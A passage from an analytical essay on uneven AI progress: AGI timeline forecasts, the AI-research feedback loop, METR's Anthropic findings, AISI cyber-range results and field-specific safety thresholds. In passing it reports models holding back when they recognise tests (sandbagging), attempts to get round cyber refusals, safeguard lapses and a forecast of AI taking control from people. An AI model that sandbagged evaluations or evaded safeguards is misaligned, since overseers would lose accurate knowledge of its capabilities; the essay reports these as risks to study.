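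A more informative test would take a random sample of the tasks that models fail in one year, keep it private, and try new models on it later. Mertens and colleagues come closer to this in their study of office tasks, because they did not choose tasks for being hard for AI. Success rates on those tasks rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, compared with 92 points in 16 months on ARC-AGI-2. At 9 points a year, going from 70 to 95 per cent takes almost three years. A forecaster who expects every remaining gap to close as fast as an ARC benchmark will probably predict AGI too early.

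Short, self-contained puzzles that almost anyone can solve and AI can't also seem to be getting harder to find. Coloured grids were enough in 2025, but in 2026 the designers had to build interactive games. For the next generation, ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself, which few members of the public would find easy. This growing scarcity is modest support for a rounder outline in that part of the disc.

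ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but does not claim that it is AGI, because the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, unlike most situations in the world.

### Work that no program can mark

There is less evidence on Toner's harder cases, partly because the feature that makes them hard for AI also makes them hard to measure. For work without an automatic check, the natural test would be OpenAI's GDPval, in which experts compare AI's output with people's on realistic professional tasks. But according to EconoTimes, OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, so the puzzle scores don't show whether Astra meets that definition. Epoch's small trial of models on its own work provides more direct evidence. It came two months after Astra's near-perfect puzzle score, and no model met the standard for an employee.

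Car repair provides suggestive but weak evidence about context that is missing from public text. Partly (2026), a company that sells AI for repair shops, compared its specialised model with general ones on its own benchmark and announced the results in a press release. Given a vehicle's identification number and access to the web, the best general model named the exact variant of 4 cars in 20, while Partly's named 19. The difference was much smaller for finding the right part, where Partly's model scored 75 per cent and the best general one 63 per cent. When the models suggested work missing from a repair plan, 37 per cent of the suggestions from Partly's model matched work that the shop later added, compared with 17 per cent for the best general model.

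Partly, which has a product to sell, chose the test. Its model also draws on licensed manufacturers' data, so some of the difference comes from access rather than ability. Still, this is roughly the pattern Toner described, with general models weaker where the knowledge they need isn't freely available as text. The example also shows how such a gap might close one trade at a time, after a company has spent years collecting the data. Every model scored low on repair plans, and Partly says that even expert estimators rarely agree on what is missing from a plan. Without an agreed answer, it is hard to train a model or to tell when it has reached human level.

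Adversarial settings have seen clearer progress. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator Zvi reviewed Google's safety report on that model and judged the model's resistance to prompt injection world class. This gap may be easier to close than Toner's other gaps, because a developer can generate attacks automatically and check whether each one worked. But attackers can also search for new methods, so resistance to known attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to new ones. A bank or an army needs a very low failure rate before it can rely on a model, while a research group can tolerate occasional mistakes.

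The boundary between digital and physical work has moved a little. OpenAI describes Astra as the best model at using computers, and models now click far more accurately than the AI shopkeeper that reported its mistakes as bugs. Better computer use helps with the event planner's bookings but not with her walk through the venue. The ARC-AGI games take place entirely on a screen, so a score of 99.9 per cent on them is no evidence about when an AI could repair a chemist's apparatus or give him good advice on repairing it.

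## The AI Futures forecast and the ability that may speed up the rest

Practice on puzzles makes a model better at puzzles and perhaps at a few related tasks, but a model that is good at AI research could help to improve AI at every other skill. People who expect AGI soon often make this point to those who stress uneven progress. They argue that AI's memory and judgement may lag far behind its coding today, but that developers will close the remaining gaps quickly once AI can do most of the work of improving AI. If they are right, the date of AGI depends on when AI becomes good enough at AI research, and slow progress in other skills before then is weak evidence about when those skills will reach human level.

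Aschenbrenner used this argument to get from an automated researcher to the automation of nearly all remote work. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) developed it into a detailed scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its coding and then its research. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI and now helps run the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The title refers to the year the group thought most likely, but their median dates were later. Co-author Eli Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, since a more detailed story is less likely to come true.

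### The five skills with a feedback loop

In the invented example with five skills, coding reaches human level after 0.5 years, computer use after 2.5, long-term memory after 8 and laboratory skill after 14. Suppose that AI coders, once they match people, help researchers to improve every other skill m times as fast as before. A skill that would have taken T years then takes

0.5 + (T − 0.5) / m.

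If the growth rates double, long-term memory reaches human level after about 4.3 years and laboratory skill after about 7.3.

| Multiplier m | Computer use | Long-term memory | Laboratory skill | Years between first and last skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no speed-up) | 2.5 | 8 | 14 | 13.5 |
| 1.3 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

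The date when long-term memory reaches human level depends so heavily on the multiplier that a forecaster who measured today's progress in it perfectly could still get the date wrong by more than six years. At a multiplier of 10, all five skills reach human level within about 16 months of one another, much as they would in the cone picture, although the profile was very uneven at the start.

The table assumes that the speed-up helps every skill equally. If laboratory skill gained nothing from it, because progress there depends on robots and physical experiments, a multiplier of 2 would leave its date at 14 years but move the date for long-term memory to 4.3 years. The gap between them would grow from six years to almost ten.

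The table also assumes that good coding is enough to start the loop. If running a research project required long-term memory, the speed-up could begin only once memory arrived, after eight years. That would be too late to make memory arrive sooner, and laboratory skill would take 11 years instead of 7.3.

### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attempts to calculate the multiplier instead of assuming it. The group largely avoids the term AGI and forecasts five milestones, the first three of which concern only AI research.

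| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Can do all of an AI company's coding, replacing its entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Can do all AI research and development, with the judgement of the company's best researcher |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
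| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best people by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The exact test for the automated coder is whether the system, working alone with 5 per cent of the company's computing power, would be as productive as all the company's human coders working without AI. The group's 2026 updates use a simpler test, which is whether the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. TED-AI is the closest of the five to AGI as most people use the term, though it has to match top experts. It is achieved when a system could automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States after three months' preparation with a large technology company's resources.

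Between the first two milestones, the model tracks "research taste", the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. In the group's recent estimates, an experiment chosen by a top researcher is worth about four times as much as one chosen by a median researcher. If AI already has good taste when it automates coding, the second milestone follows quickly. The model therefore allows for AI's skills within AI research to develop somewhat unevenly.

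What happens after that depends on how much better taste speeds up research and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's median settings in December 2025, each doubling of the speed-up would take 20 per cent longer than the last if taste alone improved, so the feedback loop would gradually weaken. In 38 per cent of his simulations, though, each doubling took less time than the one before.

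The forecasting model behind *AI 2027* had a faster feedback loop, partly because of a mistake. The model implied that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast, as the five-skill table also assumes. The AI Futures Project found that correcting this, and lowering its estimate of how much AI helps before it fully automates coding, delayed the predicted coding milestone by about two years.

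The model simulates coding and research taste in some detail, but it is least detailed on the step that matters most for uneven progress, the conversion of research ability into general ability. The group describes this conversion as "very rough". The model does not simulate an automated researcher working on long-term memory, finding a method and testing it, so it provides little evidence that better AI research would close the other gaps.

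### Three ways to date the automated coder

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses three methods to forecast when the automated coder will arrive, and each forecaster decides how much weight to give each method.

The oldest method extends METR's time horizons. The forecaster chooses the horizon an automated coder would need and works out how long AI will take to reach it. In April 2026 Kokotajlo chose an 80% horizon of one year of work, or about 2,000 hours. Reaching that from three hours would take about 9.4 doublings, or just over three years at four months per doubling.

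Kokotajlo's earlier requirement of a horizon of three years of work would add only about six months. The forecast depends much more on whether each doubling takes as long as the last. The forecasters expect doublings to speed up, because a system that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. If each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before, 9.4 doublings would take 25 months instead of 37, and the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) includes the objection that changing this one parameter can move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049.

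The forecasters now prefer a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. If uplift is U today, the remainder doubles every D months and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, the time left is

D × log₂((20 − 1) / (U − 1)).

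In August, Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months. On those estimates, the automated coder was 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, away and would arrive in spring 2028.

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Months until an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 |
| 2 | 5 months | 21 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 15 |
| 4 | 5 months | 13 |

The evidence covers this whole range. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in April, up from 1.25-fold seven months earlier, while a METR study found only 1.04- to 1.2-fold. METR thinks its estimate is too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value.

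The third method uses the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on Epoch's index. The forecaster guesses what the company's revenue would be when it first had an automated coder, and extends the trend to that amount. This evidence is indirect, since revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power the company devotes to customers.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident in it. But he chose the uncertain inputs himself, and the forecasters admit they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views. So the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if three groups had worked separately.

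### How the dates moved

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The first three rows give medians, and the last gives the year in which both men think the milestone is likely. The superhuman coder in *AI 2027* was somewhat harder to achieve than an automated coder, so the delay at the start of 2026 was slightly larger than it looks. The delay came mostly from changes to the model rather than from AI performing worse than expected.

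The later changes came more from new evidence. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland cite faster growth in METR's time horizons and the sudden popularity of coding agents. In August they moved their dates only slightly earlier. They also judged that events were moving at about 70 to 90 per cent of the pace of the *AI 2027* scenario. At 75 per cent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

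The forecast changed most on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, gave only a 50 per cent chance of one before 2029. The update's estimates of the chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent.

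The main cause was METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic, from which the forecasters inferred that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large speed-up by November. The forecasters then kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, which gave a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. This is a reasonable way to use a surprising observation, but it relies on a few unusual simulations from a model that had just failed a test. Lifland and colleagues say that they published quickly because of the urgency and that they have no firm explanation of where the model went wrong.

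They also tried simpler methods. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gives a date of July or September 2027, and extending staff-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. These methods depend less on the model, but several rely on data from the same company.

### Is the loop already running?

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, drawing on internal data and about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

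The main measurement is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on it at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considers two explanations for the lower figure, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

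METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, while other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. By that estimate, if progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI alone makes it 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times as fast. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, AI alone makes it about 1.3 times as fast. In the five-skill example, long-term memory would reach human level after 4.9 years at 1.7 times the speed and after 6.3 years at 1.3 times.

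The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. People still direct the research, and most of the benefit comes from AI assisting them. This is some of the best evidence so far that the feedback loop has begun, but it is not evidence that the loop can continue without people.

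Anthropic's statements are broadly consistent with METR's, but its public ones are more cautious. In August the company publicly described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a fuller, unpublished version put the central estimate only slightly below twofold, though Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. In September Anthropic also reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings. Even if the share is accurate, it can't be converted directly into a speed-up, because the work Claude leads may be the easiest part.

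An independent study by Kirgis and colleagues in July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, reported less favourable results for AI as a researcher. It gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results. The two cases suggest that AI could do the engineering before it could reliably produce research that specialists would accept, though they are too few to establish a general failure rate, and newer models have appeared since.

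Outsiders also cannot check much of the case for a strong loop. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the redactions include METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defends the redactions by saying that the details could help others go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but forecasters must then rely on METR's judgement.

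### Where the loop could stall

AI research requires several skills and a lot of waiting. Suppose that a project spends half its time on coding, a quarter on deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and a quarter on waiting for experiments. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the project takes 55 per cent of its former time, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even if coding took no time, the project would be only twice as fast. A larger speed-up would require better decisions or faster experiments.

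The figures from Anthropic show a similar gap between individual productivity and overall progress. Staff who use its best internal model say AI makes them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express, yet the company's models are improving only about twice as fast. The staff may be overestimating, and some had only recently begun using that model. But if their estimate were right and the pace of progress grew as a fixed power of productivity, a 12-fold gain and a 1.7-fold speed-up would imply a power of about 0.21. Doubling the pace again would take another 26-fold gain in productivity. If the productivity gain so far were only fourfold, the next doubling would take about a sixfold gain.

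Limited computing power for experiments is the most obvious reason for such a gap. The forecasters include it in their model, but argue that better research taste gets more out of each experiment. Lifland also expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move to research that needs less computation. Halstead cites early results from P-Zero Research, an evaluation group, in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. P-Zero had not published those results when he cited them. Choosing a research direction for the next year is also much harder to check than those tasks.

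AI's ability is very uneven even within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on large, easy-to-check software tasks than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on typical internal tasks at AI companies than on METR's. The horizon is therefore 40 to 60 times longer on the easy-to-check tasks than on the internal ones. That gap is nearly six doublings, or about two years of progress if each doubling takes four months. An AI company could therefore have an AI that codes extremely well on some projects well before it could replace its engineers.

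Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Naam finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in this ordinary work than METR's benchmark trend or *AI 2027* would suggest. The length of tasks that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability at OpenAI also grew far more slowly from June to October than either predicted.

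Naam's evidence and METR's do not necessarily conflict. He used little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, and METR's main conclusion concerns well-specified tasks. AI could be improving twice as fast on those tasks but much more slowly on messier work. If so, whether the loop speeds up further depends on how much of AI research can be turned into well-specified tasks.

Learning physical skills requires data from the physical world. An automated researcher can test a new training method on a computer, but it can't learn how a faulty pump behaves without data from real pumps. TED-AI only has to do remote jobs, so the group's date for it does not cover most laboratory work. Lifland does expect AI to speed up hardware design and production, which would give the loop more computing power, though with longer delays than in software.

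In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI might overcome data shortages by learning from its own interactions in simulations and the real world. They accept that self-improvement could in theory make growth rates rise without limit. In practice, they expect some friction to slow growth and produce an S-curve, but they don't know when. The S-curve would still support the argument for a short timeline if it levelled off after AI had surpassed people in every skill, but if it levelled off earlier, AI would still be behind people in some skills.

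### Does AI research need what AI lacks?

The critics' strongest argument is that the missing abilities may be the ones AI research needs. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen debates this with Abram Demski. Both work on the theory of intelligent systems and worry about the risks from advanced AI. Demski puts the chance of rapid, open-ended self-improvement by 2029 at about 50 per cent. Benson-Tilsen thinks that people who are confident of AGI within ten years have not justified an essential step in their argument.

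Benson-Tilsen questions whether AI's mastery of many new tasks is a reason to expect it to master truly novel ones. He argues that a strong mind depends on many ideas about how to learn and think. Evolution found these ideas through an immense search, and people have rediscovered few of them. As evidence, he points out that AI needs far more data than people do and performs much worse on unfamiliar problems than a person with the same knowledge would.

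Demski agrees with much of this description, but says *AI 2027* persuaded him that AI only has to keep improving at the skills that drive AI research, and that its other skills can catch up later. He also doubts that the weaknesses are fundamental. In one research competition, for example, models trained on roughly as much text as a person encounters reached about GPT-2's level of language ability.

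An audience member at an earlier debate between the two compared this optimism to whack-a-mole, because someone can always suggest a fix for a known weakness, but AI probably has others that nobody has identified. Demski replies that capability research allows unlimited attempts, so researchers can keep fixing weaknesses until none are left. People also don't have to fix them all themselves, because at some point AI could take over the work.

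Unlimited attempts make eventual success more likely, but it could still be far off. If there are ten weaknesses and people need three years to fix each one, the work could take decades. Demski's case for a short timeline therefore depends on AI taking over this work while it still has important weaknesses, which is possible only if AI research doesn't require the missing skills.

Evidence since then has weakened one of Benson-Tilsen's premises. Demski himself complained that models' proofs of new theorems usually contained a basic error, often assuming the conclusion. But Genewein and colleagues recount that by autumn 2026 models had written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with computer-checked proofs. AI can evidently produce some results that are new to people. However, mathematics allows automatic checks that most decisions about AI research lack, so these results only partly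 answer the question about novelty.

Long-term memory is the clearest test of whether AI can take over AI research before it matches humans in every ability. Kokotajlo considers continual learning and learning from little data the two most plausible limits of current methods. He doesn't know how far AI is from human level in either, but he suspects that it can do AI research without them. A company could pool what thousands of agents learn, store their notes in enormous file systems and retrain the model regularly. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and Kokotajlo's forecast depends on them working well enough for AI to automate the search for a real solution.

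Some people who take the argument seriously don't accept the new dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report. He also reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI systems could take control from people within 6 to 12 months.

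Progress in software gives warning of similar progress in other work, but a strong loop would shorten that warning. If the pace doubled, the warning time would halve. The public may also get the warning late, because the first signs appear inside AI companies. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR also thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, and the public learned of that assessment only in November.

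## Cyber and biology capabilities in 2026 as a test of readiness

The early-warning threshold that Anthropic's July models may have crossed covers only automated research. AI companies set separate thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. In 2026, AI's ability to attack computer networks grew faster than the specialists who measure it had forecast. In biology, models did well on written tests, but there was little evidence that they helped beginners in a laboratory. A government that expected AI's abilities to widen evenly would have prepared for both kinds of attack at the same time.

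### A year of cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures 80% time horizons on cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

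Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used the same method with ten security professionals. It estimated that AI's offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

By a rough calculation, these differences shift a planner's forecast by more than a year. AISI puts the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. An eight-hour horizon is 30 times longer, or 4.9 doublings away. AI would reach it in late 2028 if the horizon doubles every eight months, or in August 2027 if it doubles every 4.7 months. Yet Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to establish a horizon, and AISI had few human timings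 for them. But AISI also limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, which understates what the best models can do.

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where an attacker has to complete a long chain of steps. It estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete its 32-step range, "The Last Ones". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete AISI's second range.

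Those ranges had no active defenders, so AISI built a harder one called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted route to the target. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

| Date | Cyber result or estimate |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | AISI estimates a doubling time of 8 months |
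| February 2026 | AISI estimates 4.7 months |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview completes the 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Spring 2026 | A newer version completes it in 6 of 10, and the second range in 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra solves Zero Energy in 11 of 11 completed runs, GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12 |

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and that a model solved the test the first time AISI used it. Progress in 2026 was also faster than AISI had forecast, even though AISI kept revising its forecasts upwards, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

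AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network was small, had automated protection but no human defenders, and lacked the cloud services that most organisations use. A set-up error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but thought the newest models might already be able to compromise some UK company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

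### Did cyber break away from the rest?

Epoch's general index stayed near its trend during these months, so a forecaster who watched only the index would have seen steady progress and no particular reason to worry about network security in 2026.

Some of the contrast comes from how the ranges are scored. A model solves a range only if it completes the whole chain, so a small gain in reliability can greatly increase how often it succeeds. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that completed the chain in 30 per cent of its attempts would succeed at each step 96.3 per cent of the time. Raising the success rate per step to 98.4 per cent would double the number of complete solutions.

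The doubling times don't have this problem, and they give the cone picture some support up to February. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months for cyber was close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's software results, so the two were advancing at similar rates. The evidence for a separate spike in cyber begins with the spring models, when AISI's time-horizon tasks were becoming too easy to measure those models well.

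Progress was also uneven within cyber. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security testing firm Irregular, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models scored almost the same on evasion, at 52 and 51 per cent. If evasion continues to lag, organisations that watch their networks closely and respond quickly will keep an advantage that secure software alone would not give them.

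### Written tests and laboratory work

The best direct evidence on whether AI helps beginners with biology comes from a randomised trial of 153 novices. They attempted a core sequence of laboratory tasks with help from either mid-2025 AI models or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group.

Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. A rough 95 per cent interval for the effect of AI on the completion rate runs from a fall of nine percentage points to a rise of six, and a rise of six would nearly double the rate. The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't rule out a useful amount of help.

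Modest help from AI is particularly hard to detect in a task with many steps. Suppose a task has five steps and a novice has a 50 per cent chance of completing each one. About 3 per cent of novices will finish. If AI raises the chance at each step to 55 per cent, about 5 per cent will finish. A trial would need around 1,700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

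A model can do much better on written biology questions than its users do at the bench because the person who writes a question has already chosen the relevant facts and put them into words. A novice at the bench has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it accurately before the model can help, then understand the answer and carry it out by hand. Cyber tests leave out much less of the real task, since both the test and the attack take place on computers.

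The trial is also old for this field. Epoch's index has risen by about 17 points since GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, and people have had more practice using AI. By October 2026, researchers had not published a comparable trial with that year's models.

Most of the newer evidence comes from tests in which no person does lab work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three, in which the model predicts which hypotheses 21 unpublished experiments will support, devises new computational methods, and runs a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms. SecureBio, an independent biosecurity group, found the model highly capable in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), but saw mixed changes from earlier models, with no distinct jump. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worries that such results may understate a model's ability if it recognises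 that it is being tested and holds back.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In May 2025, it added safeguards against help with known weapons because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make them. It has kept such safeguards on its leading models since. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, but wrote that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

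This judgement is compatible with the trial, which measured help to novices only. Novices may gain little from better advice if they lack practical skill, while a team with a laboratory and trained staff may gain much more. The trial is therefore not grounds for dismissing the danger from experts.

### Thresholds for one field at a time

To set a threshold for a specific field, a company starts with a harm and works out what a model would have to do to make that harm much easier to cause. It then chooses tests for that ability and decides in advance which safeguards will follow if the model passes them. This doesn't require predicting AGI or even agreeing on what it is.

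A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target given only a broad goal. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High", one level below Critical, as a precaution. In August it wrote that it could not rule out Critical for the coming GPT-6 Astra, and in September it gave the model that rating.

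Outside tests give this rating mixed support. Irregular found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that even GPT-6.2 solved none of the 15 hardest challenges. Zero Energy is closer to the second part of the definition, because AISI gave the models a goal and no hints, but it is a simulation. OpenAI gave the rating before outside tests had settled the question, which allowed it to put safeguards in place earlier.

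OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports separate tests for biology, cyber and AI self-improvement. The resulting ratings show that two models released on the same day can need different precautions.

| Field | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical |
| Biology and chemistry | High | High |
| AI self-improvement | High | Below High |

If OpenAI had used a single rating for general ability, it would have had to either overrate biology as Critical or underrate cyber as High.

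Readiness still depends on how well the safeguards work. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused the requests in one biology test when OpenAI's outer filters were off. OpenAI supplied a corrected version, and versions with the full set of safeguards refused throughout. The lapse did not come from a rise in capability, so a capability threshold would not have caught it.

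Safeguards on a company's own service also can't control a model that anyone can download and modify. AISI found that recent open models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. The NCSC expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. When a closed model is rated Critical, network defenders therefore have a fairly definite period to prepare before open models have similar abilities.

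Planning around the median dates of Metaculus's two AGI questions, in 2028 and 2032, would have led to much later deadlines. Either forecast could be exactly right and still be a poor guide to when a hospital should secure its network.

### Preparing in order of arrival

Toner wants people to ask which abilities will arrive first and how far apart. If progress is uneven, she argues, people should push biodefence and cyberdefence forward now, in the hope that these become some of AI's strongest uses instead of lagging behind. Waiting for better AI before working hard on defensive uses might make sense if all abilities improved together. She makes the same argument about using AI for safety research.

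In cyber, a model that finds flaws can help attackers exploit them or defenders repair them. AISI reports that defenders have already made significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with such models. But restricting a model to delay attackers may also delay defenders. Infobae notes that the tighter restrictions on GPT-6.2 make it less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

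Much of the preparation needs no AI. The NCSC wants organisations to fix known flaws within hours instead of days, disconnect systems that don't need internet access, and replace old systems they can't monitor. It also tells them to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, acknowledged that none of this advice was new but said it had become more urgent.

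Biodefence takes longer to prepare than cyber defence, where defenders can make at least some changes in days. Extra vaccine production or better outbreak detection requires buildings, equipment and trained people, which a government can't acquire in the four to seven months by which open models trail closed ones. An inconclusive trial is therefore a weaker reason to wait in biology than in cyber.

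Governments can apply the same approach to their own rules. Xavier proposes "if-then" triggers for public institutions, so that a given capability or pattern of incidents automatically leads to tighter access or independent review. He also wants institutions to review their arrangements every three to six months and make sure they work whether progress slows, continues or speeds up. The proposal draws on existing reports and has not been trialled, but AISI's figures support the short interval. At 4.7 months per doubling, the cyber horizon grows 2.4-fold in six months and nearly sixfold in a year.

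### What a single date does better

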